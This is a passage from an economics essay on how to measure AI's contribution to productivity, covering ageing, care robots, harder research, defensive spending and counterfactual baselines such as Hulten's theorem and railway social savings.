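Acemoglu and Restrepo's later industry data don't settle whether ageing raises or lowers value added per worker overall. In 24 countries between 1995 and 2007, a 10-point increase in ageing went with a 1.9 per cent fall in value added per worker, but the standard error was 3.8 per cent, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a moderate gain. The differences between industries are clearer. The same increase in ageing raised value added per worker by 16 per cent more in industries where robots can easily replace workers, such as metal products, than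 in those where they can't, such as farming.

That result helps to explain why studies disagree. A country with a large car industry can automate its way around a shortage of young workers more easily than one whose jobs are mostly in shops, schools and hospitals. Comparisons between countries also mix the effects of ageing with those of pensions and labour law. Comparisons between US states avoid this, but they miss some of the adjustment that optimists rely on, because an ageing state can't lower the national interest rate. Maestas and colleagues found that capital per worker rose by about 1 per cent for each 10 per cent rise in the share of older people. The increase in capital was not statistically significant and was too small to make up for the losses.

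The effect of ageing on output per hour is therefore uncertain. The American evidence points to a loss, but another country with more industry to automate might avoid it.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Care is among the services that could benefit most from labour-saving machines, because ageing increases demand for care while reducing the supply of workers. Japan's government expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. The work is physically hard and pays little more than the minimum wage.

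Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, studied 857 Japanese nursing homes in 2017. About a quarter of them had at least one robot. The most common kind monitors residents and alerts staff when someone has left bed or fallen. Others help carers lift residents or help residents move about.

Homes that buy robots tend to be larger and to have a personnel manager, so differences between homes with and without robots could be due to good management rather than the robots. The researchers therefore used regional differences in subsidies, which typically covered half of a robot's price, up to about $1,000. Some regional governments planned to subsidise many more robots per nursing home than others, and homes in those regions were more likely to have robots. The regions had similar labour markets and were ageing at similar rates.

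By this method, robots raised total staff numbers by about 26 per cent. The increase was entirely among workers on flexible contracts, who are often part-time. Robots also made managers less likely to report trouble keeping staff, and had no significant effect on revenue growth. The size of the staffing effect is doubtful, since the simple comparison gave only 3 to 8 per cent. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes struggling to recruit are more likely to buy robots, which would make the simple figure too low.

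A later study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), points to smaller effects, based on surveys of homes in 2020 and 2022. The researchers' summary for the Cato Institute reports that doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with 3 per cent more care staff. Bed sores and the use of restraints declined as homes adopted robots, but robots that help residents move were associated with more falls. ITIF (2024), a US think tank, puts the associated rise in productivity and revenue at 2 per cent. These are correlations, and well-run homes may both buy more robots and provide better care.

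Robots did not reduce the number of workers in either study. If they help homes keep staff who would otherwise have left, the offset comes from a larger supply of labour rather than higher output per hour. This could even look like a loss of productivity, because a home with 26 per cent more staff and the same revenue would have about 21 per cent less revenue per employee. But Eggleston and colleagues had no data on hours. Two part-timers may have replaced one full-time worker, so output per hour might not have changed.

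The robots of 2017 mostly did one job each, so the study provides little evidence about modern AI. Since then, Japanese nursing homes have begun to use AI for safety monitoring, dementia support and shift scheduling. Eggleston and colleagues think the benefits of robots may persist as these AI systems spread, but they did not measure the systems' effects.

### Measuring the output of care

Cars are easy to count, but a hospital's output is hard to define, as Sytsma notes. Patients and nursing home residents want, among other things, to avoid pain, falls and infections, but invoices don't record the falls that were prevented. Japanese nursing homes charge regulated prices and are usually almost full, so better care can't raise their prices and can add few residents.

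Statisticians can value a care home's output at what it cost to produce, count the days of care, or count the days and adjust for quality. If monitoring robots save a home a tenth of its carers' time, the home can either cut paid hours by 10 per cent or keep the hours and use them to provide care worth 10 per cent more to residents. This example ignores the cost of the robots and assumes that wages are the only other cost.

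| Method of measuring output | Recorded growth in output per hour if the home cuts hours | If it improves care |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of production | 0% | 0% |
| Days of care | 11% | 0% |
| Days of care adjusted for quality | 11% | 10% |

The cost method shows no gain whether the home cuts hours or carers spend the saved time on other care, because measured output always moves in line with hours. Counting days of care captures the saving only if the home cuts hours. Lee and colleagues found that carers in homes with robots shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks, so it may be common for carers to reuse the saved time. The gain would then be missing because output is mismeasured, not because conditions are worsening.

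As nursing home residents get older and frailer, a day of care takes more work, much as a tonne of copper takes more work when the ore is poorer. Unless statisticians adjust for residents' needs, recorded productivity will fall even if staff are as capable as before. Without that adjustment, a robot that lets the same staff look after frailer people would produce no recorded growth, and the statistics would also miss improvements in residents' comfort.

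Some of the benefit may also appear in a different industry. If a lifting machine stops nursing home staff from leaving with bad backs, and the home can stay open as a result, a resident's daughter may be able to keep her job at a bank instead of caring for her mother at home. GDP counts her work at the bank but not the unpaid care she would otherwise have provided. The accounts would then record that output under banking, even though it depended partly on the lifting machine.

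## Harder research, complex systems and defensive spending

Unlike the metal content of ore, the difficulty of the next discovery can't be measured in advance, so economists infer it from how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. By that measure, research has become much harder since the 1970s, so an AI system that speeds it up may only keep progress at its old pace. Large systems also tend to cost more to change and supervise as they grow, and people have to pay for protection against crime. In both areas, AI can create some of the work it helps to do.

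### Research effort and its results

The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by research effort. They measure effort as research and development (R&D) spending divided by a scientist's wage, which gives the number of scientists the money could hire if it bought nothing else. Clancy's review of the debate for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000 and $80 million when they earn $80,000. Its effort is 1,000 "effective" researchers in both cases.

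Bloom and colleagues choose a measure of results that suits each field. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore grew by about 7 per cent a year without making chips improve any faster. Crop yields kept growing only because agricultural research expanded substantially. In medicine, where they measure effort by the number of scientific articles or clinical trials, the years of life saved per article or trial fell.

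"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares research effort with growth in total factor productivity (TFP) across the whole US economy since the 1930s. Research effort has to double about every 13 years, or grow 5.5 per cent a year, just to keep TFP growing at the same rate.

### How much effort it takes to stand still

Most economists who model research use a version of this equation, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies to AI:

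*growth rate of technology = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β*

R is research effort, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. The growth rate stays the same only if R^λ grows as fast as A^β, so

*growth of effort needed to stand still = (β ÷ λ) × growth rate of technology*

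If technology grows 1.7 per cent a year and research effort has to grow 5.5 per cent a year to sustain that rate, β ÷ λ is a little over 3. In the hypothetical economy below, λ is 1 and human research effort grows only 3 per cent a year.

| Year | Effort needed for steady growth | Human effort | Increase AI must supply | Technology growth without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 1.7% |
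| 10 | 170 | 134 | 27% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 290 | 181 | 61% | 1.3% |

By year 20, AI has raised research effort by 61 per cent, yet technology is growing no faster than at the start. Without AI, the level of technology in year 20 would be only about 5 per cent lower, because AI's effect on the growth rate builds gradually.

In AI research, effort must grow far faster to keep progress steady. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. They assume that it has tripled each year. They also assume that research effort has tripled each year, because staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips a little more than threefold. If both figures are right, β ÷ λ is about 1, and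 progress would slow at a laboratory that only doubled its effort every year.

These figures are rough, and one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year, which would imply that research has much weaker diminishing returns. Research effort is probably also growing faster now, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Good data on efficiency growth mostly end in 2024, so it is hard to tell how much extra progress the added effort has produced.

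AI research gets harder because, as Tadepalli points out, researchers can find each idea only once, and they have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from the web pages used to train models.

### Objections to the evidence

Part of the dispute is over whether to measure research gains in percentages or absolute amounts. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields grew from roughly 100 bushels per acre to 150, that yearly gain fell from 1.5 per cent of the yield to 1 per cent. Bloom and colleagues would call this a fall in research productivity. Their critics answer that the same effort produced the same amount of extra corn each year, so research did not get harder.

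Percentage growth is the right measure for a study of economic growth, because steady growth in GDP per head requires steady percentage growth in technology. But the critics' objection to the word "harder" has some merit. A miner with poorer ore gets less metal from the same work, whereas corn breeders achieved as much per year in 2008 as in 1980. Research appears to be getting worse partly because steady percentage growth requires a larger absolute gain every year.

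Measuring effort is also difficult. If half the R&D budget in Clancy's example goes on equipment, the industry's equipment budget rises from $10 million to $40 million. It could then buy up to four times as much equipment with the same number of effective researchers, which makes the fall in research productivity more striking. Dividing spending by wages can understate the growth of effort even more at AI laboratories, because computing makes up much of their spending and its price falls rapidly while wages do not. If the price of computing halved, a laboratory with a flat budget could run twice as many experiments, but the wage-based measure would show no increase in effort and would therefore overstate how productive its research was.

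Other critics think researchers have looked at the wrong results. Chips can improve by using less energy as well as by holding more transistors. Clancy also reports Guzey and Rischel's argument that progress consists mainly of new kinds of technology, such as the car, rather than improvements to old ones. If so, research on each technology could have diminishing returns while research as a whole stayed as productive as ever.

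Broader measures are the best reply because they include gains from new technologies. Years of life saved, for example, include the benefits of antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy, yet the return on medical research still fell. Companies pursue profit through whatever technology will bring it, and those in the United States, China and Germany have needed more and more R&D to achieve a given percentage increase in sales or market value. The company figures are less convincing than the medical ones, because a firm can increase its sales by entering a bigger market without inventing anything.

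TFP is broader still, but it is a poor measure for identifying offsetting gains because its growth also slows for reasons other than harder research. Clancy notes that it slows when consumers spend more on services or workers move house less often, and it also slows when ageing makes work less productive. It would therefore be circular to blame all of the slowdown on harder research and then credit AI with offsetting it. The chip and medical cases avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that research itself has become harder, even though the 13-year estimate is the one that matters for GDP.

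The most serious recent challenge comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which uses 45 years of data on the patents of all US firms to examine separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. Patents per unit of R&D have been rising. Firms whose patenting grows faster also have faster growth in labour productivity, and this relation has been fairly steady. Firms' growth from sources unrelated to patents has declined.

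A patent can cover a breakthrough or a trivial change, so more patents need not mean more good ideas. Similarly, scientific papers per author held steady through most of the twentieth century and have risen slightly since, but citations suggest that the typical paper has become less disruptive. However, Fort and colleagues find that the relation between patents and productivity growth has not weakened, as it should have if patents had become much less valuable. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* proposes that ideas have instead become harder to sell. If so, AI that made research cheaper would address the wrong problem, and AI that helped good products reach customers might do more for growth.

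Research productivity could also have fallen because of how societies organise science. Companies have withdrawn from basic research, scientists are older and careers depend more on citations. A better funding system might reverse that kind of decline, but not one caused by a shortage of easy discoveries. Clancy finds few exceptions to the rule that steady percentage progress takes growing effort. The rule seems well established, but the reason for it is still an open question.

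### The apple-picking model

The research equation represents all knowledge as one number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli calls this implausible, since it means some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop the assumption. They picture possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach all of them but pick slowly, while AI agents pick quickly but reach only the lower branches:

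*share of apples left = h × e^(−p − q) + (1 − h) × e^(−p)*

Here *h* is the share of apples within the agents' reach, *p* is the amount of searching by people, and *q* is the amount by agents. More searching by agents shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't affect the second.

Suppose a tree has 1,000 apples. People pick 10 per cent of the remaining apples each year, at random heights, and agents can reach only the lowest 400. The agents pick those 400 in a few weeks, a job that would have taken people nearly five years. Sending the agents out again adds nothing, and people carry on picking 10 per cent a year. If a new generation of agents can reach the lowest 500, it picks another 100, which would have taken people less than two years. In practice, a laboratory would switch back to people before the agents had picked every apple they could reach, once human effort became better value.

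Each new generation of AI models therefore causes a jump in the level of technology, after which growth returns to its old rate. If new models arrived steadily, the jumps would add up to faster growth. If models stopped improving, growth would fall back to the human rate, but the earlier gains would remain.

A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible shows the difference between improvements that are hard to find and those that are easy to find. Between May 2024 and early 2026, 77 successive records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. People devised a new method of adjusting the model during training that saved 21 per cent in one step. Two of the improvements found with AI saved about 1 per cent each, by replacing slow code with faster library functions and by combining two operations. In another project, an AI agent spent two days trying about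 700 changes to code that its expert owner had already tuned by hand, and found around 20 that together made training 11 per cent faster.

From such cases, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in March 2026 agents could advance a well-studied problem by between a week and a month of professional work before they stalled. That estimate will have dated quickly, since newer agents can solve harder problems. Their model also leaves out some effects of AI, such as helping people make discoveries faster, and the possibility that each human discovery brings new ones within the agents' reach. Tadepalli objects that the model treats AI labour as abundant, although laboratories have limited computing power to run it on.

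### Systems that get costlier to change

Drug development is the best-measured case of costs that rise as knowledge and rules accumulate. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of R&D had halved about every nine years since 1950. One reason is that a new drug has to improve on good existing ones, many of which are now cheap. Another is that regulators tend to tighten safety requirements after each failure and seldom relax them.

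Benjamin Jones (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. Suppose finding a promising molecule accounts for a fifth of the cost of developing a drug, and clinical trials and failures account for most of the rest. If AI halves the cost of finding molecules, the total cost falls by 10 per cent. With costs doubling every nine years, that saving would offset less than a year and a half of increases. AI that predicted which drugs would fail in trials could save far more.

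Drug approvals per dollar of R&D spending stopped falling around 2010 and then recovered a little, well before companies made much use of modern AI. Anyone who assumed that the decline continued would therefore wrongly credit AI with offsetting it.

Software can decay without any change in the world around it. *Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) studied more than 15 years of changes to a telephone switching system's software, which was millions of lines long. The evidence that the code had become harder to change was mixed but on the whole persuasive, and the developers agreed that it had. Changes increasingly affected several parts of the system at once.

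AI could both relieve this problem and add to it. Suppose ten engineers maintain a million lines of code. An AI assistant doubles the amount each can maintain, which should free five of them for other work. But the assistant also makes new code easier to write, so the system grows to two million lines and all ten are needed to maintain it. If customers value the new features, the company is better off, and the gain shows up as output. If much of the new code is clutter, AI has offset extra maintenance work that it created. Counting lines of code per engineer, as some AI laboratories do, cannot distinguish the two cases.

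Complying with regulation also costs firms money, although less than many complaints suggest. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, used data on employees' occupations and tasks to estimate that firms spent an average of 1.34 per cent of their wage bill on compliance between 2002 and 2014, and that the share rose over the period. The estimate excludes equipment and outside lawyers. An AI system that did half of this work would save the average firm less than 1 per cent of its wage bill. Regulators might also ask for more reports if reports took less work to write, just as cheaper processing leads mines to treat poorer ore. Rising compliance costs are not all waste, because the rules may produce benefits such as cleaner air or safer banks.

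### Spending to prevent harm

In *Is Growth Obsolete?* (1972), William Nordhaus and James Tobin used a measure of economic welfare that left out "regrettables", meaning spending that people would rather not need, such as commuting, police and national defence. Economists now usually call this defensive spending. A lock makes a household safer than it would be without one, but if burglaries become more common and everyone buys a better lock, people are at best as safe as before and have less money for other things.

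GDP treats spending on protection differently depending on who buys it. The table assumes that a domestic supplier provides $100 of security against computer crime, using workers who would otherwise be idle.

| Purchase | Immediate effect on GDP |
|---|---|
| A household subscribes to a service that blocks scam calls | +$100, as consumption |
| The government hires police to investigate hacking | +$100, as government consumption |
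| A company buys software that it will use for several years | +$100, as investment |
| A company pays for a month of network monitoring | None, because the cost reduces the company's own value added |

More crime can therefore raise GDP. If the added security workers come from other jobs, total GDP may hardly change, but it contains more security and less of everything else. If a bank hires staff to stop fraud but handles the same number of payments, its recorded productivity falls.

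Theft mostly doesn't affect GDP directly. When a swindler takes $1,000 from a pensioner, money changes hands but production doesn't change, so an AI filter that prevents the theft adds nothing directly to GDP. An attack that shuts down a factory does lower GDP because production is lost, so preventing the attack keeps GDP up.

Deducting defensive spending from GDP would be problematic because the category is hard to define. Heating prevents cold and food prevents hunger, but few people would call either a regrettable necessity. The category is more useful for interpreting changes over time. When a threat grows and people add protection in response, the extra protection offsets a worsening condition, and statisticians should not count it as a rise in living standards.

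Protection can cost far more than criminals gain. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) reports that a network of hijacked computers behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion preventing spam. This case is extreme, and the paper found that for older crimes such as tax and benefit fraud, direct losses matter more than the cost of defence.

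### AI on both sides

AI that can find a flaw in a program can help both programmers who want to fix it and thieves who want to exploit it. Language models can write convincing messages for scammers, and similar models can help banks recognise them. AI's measured contribution therefore depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison.

In a simple contest model, the share of attacks that succeed equals the attackers' strength divided by the combined strength of attackers and defenders. Suppose attackers have a strength of 1 and defenders 9, and AI doubles the strength of whoever uses it. Suppose also that there are 1,000 attacks a year and each successful attack costs the victim $100,000.

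| Yearly losses | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | $10.0 million | $5.3 million |
| Attackers with AI | $18.2 million | $10.0 million |

Once attackers have AI, the defenders' AI saves $8.2 million a year, so it is well worth buying. But losses are $10 million whether everybody has AI or nobody does, so AI as a whole has saved nothing, and the defenders have to pay for their systems. "The economy without AI" can mean one where only the defenders lack AI or one where nobody has it. The first comparison suits a company deciding what to buy, and the second suits a government asking what AI has done for the country.

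AI can also change the number of attacks. If it lowered their cost enough to triple their number, losses with AI on both sides would be $30 million. But software defenders have an advantage that the simple contest leaves out, because a flaw, once fixed, stays fixed in every copy that users update. If a company runs the best available AI on its program before release, it can remove most of the flaws that attackers with the same AI could find. The advantage is weaker for old equipment that nobody updates, and it lasts only until a better model comes out or the company adds new code. Fraud has no such permanent fix, because the weak point is usually a person who can be deceived in a new way.

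Reported fraud losses have risen, but it is unclear how much of the increase AI caused. Americans told the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that they had lost $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 25 per cent more than in the previous year, although the number of reports was about the same. Many victims never report a fraud, and fraudsters were becoming more successful before they had good AI tools. The totals also exclude frauds that AI filters prevented.

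Comparing companies with and without AI defences can overstate how much the defences save, because thieves move to the companies without them. Suppose two banks each lose $50 million a year to fraud. One installs an AI filter and its losses fall to $30 million, while the thieves turn to the other bank, whose losses rise to $65 million. Comparing the two banks suggests that the filter saves $35 million a year, but their combined losses have fallen by only $5 million.

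## Estimating the economy without AI

To measure AI's contribution, economists have to estimate how the economy would have performed without AI, and the estimate depends heavily on what they think people would have done instead of using it. Most of their methods are older than today's AI and come from studies of railways and industrial machinery.

### Fixed and moving baselines

The hypothetical sector whose costs would rise 3 per cent a year without AI starts with costs of 100 a year, in an economy with a total output of 2,000. After ten years, producing the same amount in the sector would cost 134 a year without AI but still costs 100 with it, including what the sector pays for the AI.

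| Baseline | Cost in the baseline | Cost with AI | Saving | Saving as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, at year 0 costs | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Moving, at year 10 costs without AI | 134 | 100 | 34 | 1.7% |

Both calculations are correct. The fixed baseline shows that the sector's customers are no better off than they were ten years ago, and the moving baseline shows how much AI contributed.

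A fixed baseline can also be a growth rate. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) estimate what AI might add to growth by looking at earlier technologies. European labour productivity grew 1.8 per cent a year between 1899 and 1913 and 3.1 per cent between 1921 and 1932, so they attribute 1.3 points to electricity. In the United States, growth rose from 1.4 per cent in 1984–95 to 2.2 per cent in 1996–2007, so they attribute 0.8 points to information technology. They conclude that AI could add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

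The calculation assumes that growth would have stayed at its old rate without the new technology. But US productivity growth was only 1.0 per cent a year from 2008 to 2017. If the underlying rate was already falling during the computer boom and averaged 1.2 per cent, information technology added one percentage point to growth. If something else helped to cause the boom, information technology added less. The growth figures alone aren't enough to determine how much it added.

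*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute. It explicitly assumes that without AI, US output per worker would grow 1.67 per cent a year and the labour force 0.33 per cent, so GDP would grow 2 per cent. In its three scenarios, AI raises GDP in 2030 to 1.6, 8.3 or 32 per cent above that path. The paper does not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

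Checking such a scenario against actual GDP requires the model's assumption of 2 per cent annual growth without AI to be right. Suppose ageing and harder research would have reduced that growth to 1.6 per cent. After six years, GDP without AI would be 2.3 per cent lower than the model assumes, a larger gap than the whole effect of AI in the mildest scenario. If actual GDP then grew by exactly 2 per cent a year, an observer relying on the model's assumption would conclude that AI had contributed nothing, although it had raised GDP by 2.4 per cent.

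### Adding up savings with Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a result that lets researchers go from savings on particular tasks to a gain for the whole economy. For a small change in costs,

*economy-wide productivity gain ≈ task's share of output × proportional fall in its cost*

If processing invoices takes up 2 per cent of output and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, output rises by about 0.2 per cent, because the people and equipment no longer needed for invoices can produce something else.

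The formula ignores how work is reallocated when a task becomes cheaper. In a competitive economy, firms have already arranged their inputs so that the last hour of work is worth about the same everywhere, so moving a few hours between uses adds almost nothing to the direct saving. For a product that other industries buy, the weight is the product's total sales divided by GDP, because a cheaper input lowers costs in every industry that uses it.

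Acemoglu (2025) applies this formula to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, and Aghion and Bunel reuse it with different numbers. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
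| Saving on labour costs in those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% |
| Product of the four, as the gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Gain in TFP growth, points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 |

Aghion and Bunel's four inputs are 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times as large as Acemoglu's, and multiplying these ratios gives the roughly tenfold difference.

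The estimates differ most in how much work AI could affect. The lower figure matches a study of whether language models could greatly reduce the time particular tasks take. The higher figure comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. It is a share of tasks rather than of output, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the two shares are similar.

Both estimates base the share of tasks where AI saves money on a study of computer vision. It found that, at the prices of the time, firms would save money by adopting AI in 23 per cent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu keeps that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall 22 per cent a year, which raises the share to about 50 per cent after ten years. Their approach is better, because there is no reason to hold the price of computing constant in a ten-year forecast.

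The estimates of labour savings come from experiments. Acemoglu averages a 14 per cent productivity gain among customer service staff and a 40 per cent gain among professionals doing writing tasks. Aghion and Bunel use a later, higher figure for customer service and add a 55.8 per cent gain among programmers, which Acemoglu left out because the task was so narrow. They treat a productivity gain as an equal cost saving, which overstates the saving. Someone who gets 40 per cent more done in an hour needs only 29 per cent less time for each task. Using 29 per cent would reduce their estimate from 0.68 to about 0.5 percentage points a year. All three experiments tested AI tools from 2023 or earlier, so they may understate what newer systems save.

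*Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, a review by OECD economists (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), suggests that AI could add 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years. That range runs from the middle of the gap described above to its upper end. The gains could be up to 50% smaller in other large rich economies.

Hulten's formula can capture an offsetting gain if researchers estimate the cost saving by comparing people with and without AI at the same time, because worsening conditions affect both groups and cancel out. If researchers instead compared costs before and after AI arrived, they would find no saving in the sector that still costs 100, and the formula would give an economy-wide gain of zero.

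The formula becomes less accurate as the savings grow. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, it gives a TFP gain of 14.4 per cent by 2030, while the full model gives 13.4 per cent. The formula overstates the gain because it holds a task's share of spending constant, although that share tends to shrink as the task gets cheaper. This error of one percentage point is small compared with the tenfold disagreement about the inputs.

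Errors can be much larger when something essential becomes scarce. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, find that allowing for such effects almost triples the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. Oil's share of spending was small before the shocks but rose steeply once oil was hard to get. The same problem can arise on the no-AI path, because removing AI makes tasks more expensive. In the example, the sector's share of output is 5 per cent with AI but would be nearly 7 per cent without it if buyers wanted the same quantity.

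The TFP gain also doesn't include everything that AI adds to GDP. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, TFP in 2030 is about 3 per cent higher than without AI, but GDP is 8.3 per cent higher, because AI makes capital more useful and firms install more of it. An economist who removes only AI's contribution to TFP from the accounts still counts equipment that firms would not have bought without AI.

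### The economy without railways

The best-known attempt to imagine an economy without a technology concerns American railways. In the 1960s the economic historian Robert Fogel asked what it would have cost in 1890 to move the same goods by canal, river and wagon. He called the extra cost the "social saving" of the railways:

*social saving = quantity carried × (unit cost without railways − unit cost with railways)*

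According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad redux*, Robert Fogel estimated that the US economy would have lost at most 5 per cent of gross national product without railways. The figure was surprisingly low because many historians had thought railways indispensable to American growth.

The 34 in the example is a social saving of this kind. Dividing it by national output gives the sector's share of output multiplied by the proportional difference in cost, which is Hulten's formula again. Leunig (2006) uses this link between savings and productivity in *Time is money*, a study of railway passengers in England and Wales, to estimate that railways accounted for about a sixth of the economy's productivity growth between 1843 and 1912.

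Historians have disagreed about what "without railways" means. According to O'Brien's review of their definitions, Hawke measured the share of national income that a country would have to divert in a given year to replace its railways. Several historians held the rest of the economy constant. Fogel also considered how Americans might have adapted, for example by digging more canals.

An economy without AI can mean one that suddenly loses AI or one that never had it. Suppose a mine has bought driverless trucks that have no cabs. If the software stopped working tomorrow, the mine would have to close until it found other trucks. If driverless trucks had never existed, the mine would have ordinary trucks and drivers, and its costs would be only somewhat higher. The cost of a sudden failure is useful for emergency planning, but it greatly overstates what AI has contributed to growth.

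Critics of Fogel argued that his method could also understate the railways' importance. Canal rates in 1890 depended on railways carrying so much of the freight. If canals had carried it all, congestion might have raised those rates. Railways also let factories serve a national market and so grow larger, a benefit that a comparison of freight costs leaves out.

Holding quantities constant causes an error in the other direction. *Social savings* (Leunig 2010), a survey of the method, compares the social saving with consumer surplus, which is the most that buyers would pay for something minus what they do pay. In Leunig's study of railway passengers, the social saving in 1912, counting both fares and time, was 14 per cent of national income, while the consumer surplus was 6 per cent. The social saving counts every train journey as one that the passenger would otherwise have made by coach or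 on foot, but many Victorians who took a train to the seaside would have stayed at home.

### What buyers would have done instead

The saving of 1.7 per cent of output in the example is also an upper bound. Without AI, buyers could still have bought the same quantity for 134 instead of 100. They would have done something else only if it was cheaper or suited them better, so they would have lost at most 34.

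| What happens without AI | Loss to buyers | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers purchase the same quantity at the higher cost | 34 | 1.7% |
| Buyers purchase about 1% less for each 1% rise in price | 30 | 1.5% |
| Buyers purchase about 2% less for each 1% rise in price | 26 | 1.3% |
| Other techniques hold the rise in cost to 2% a year | 22 | 1.1% |
| Foreign suppliers offer the same product for 120 | 20 | 1.0% |

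The second and third rows are lower because buyers give up the purchases they value least as the price rises. The last two rows hold the quantity constant and change only the best available price. In practice, buyers would probably combine these responses, making the loss even smaller.

Buying less makes only a modest difference here because the price rises by only a third. It matters much more when a technology changes costs greatly. If the cost without the technology were five times as high, the fixed-quantity saving would be 400 for every 100 now spent, but buyers who purchased 1 per cent less for each 1 per cent rise in price would lose only 161. This helps explain why Leunig's two figures for railways differ so much. When AI offsets a gradual worsening over ten years, it is usually more important to get the cost of the best alternative right than to estimate precisely how much less people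 would buy.

Without AI, a sector would almost certainly have tried harder to find alternatives. A mining company could have bought larger trucks or leached more of its ore, and a company short of clerks could have simplified its forms. Conditions might also have worsened more slowly. If AI encouraged mines to dig poorer ore by making processing cheaper, costs without AI would have risen by less than 3 per cent a year.

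The bound holds only if the sector could have obtained the extra labour and machinery at today's prices. One small sector could obtain a third more of both, but if every sector needed that much at once, wages and equipment prices would rise. The calculation also leaves out products that nobody could have bought without AI and benefits outside the sector, such as fewer power cuts for other firms. It gives an upper bound on one saving, and adding up such bounds across the economy does not give an upper bound on AI's total contribution.

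### Weak links and three kinds of productivity

A social saving is easiest to calculate for a technology that does one thing, such as moving freight, but automation has spread through thousands of tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) therefore models the US economy as a collection of tasks, each done by people or machines, and estimates how much of the growth since 1950 came from automating more of them.

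Their tasks are weak links, meaning that more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, a number that is lower when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. Suppose output depends equally on two tasks and the elasticity is 0.5. Doubling the amount of one task raises output by a third, a tenfold increase raises it by 82 per cent, and an infinite increase only doubles it. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, which lowers this limit.

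Spending on computers supports the assumption. A modern chip has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the shift of spending towards slowly improving sectors reduced cumulative US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

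The model has three kinds of productivity. Machines get better at the tasks they perform, people may get better at theirs, and "other" productivity includes better products and any change in how well the economy allocates its resources. The official statistics already count education as an increase in labour input, so people's productivity here excludes most of the benefit of more schooling. The growth rates combine as follows:

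*TFP growth = other growth + people's growth + capital's share of income × (machines' growth − people's growth)*

For US private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew 1.2 per cent a year and capital's share averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people's growth and other growth together came to −0.1 per cent a year, and that machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The equation then gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 per cent a year.

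They obtain the −0.1 in three steps:

1. From output per hour and labour's share of income, they calculate that labour's effective productivity grew 2.3 per cent a year.
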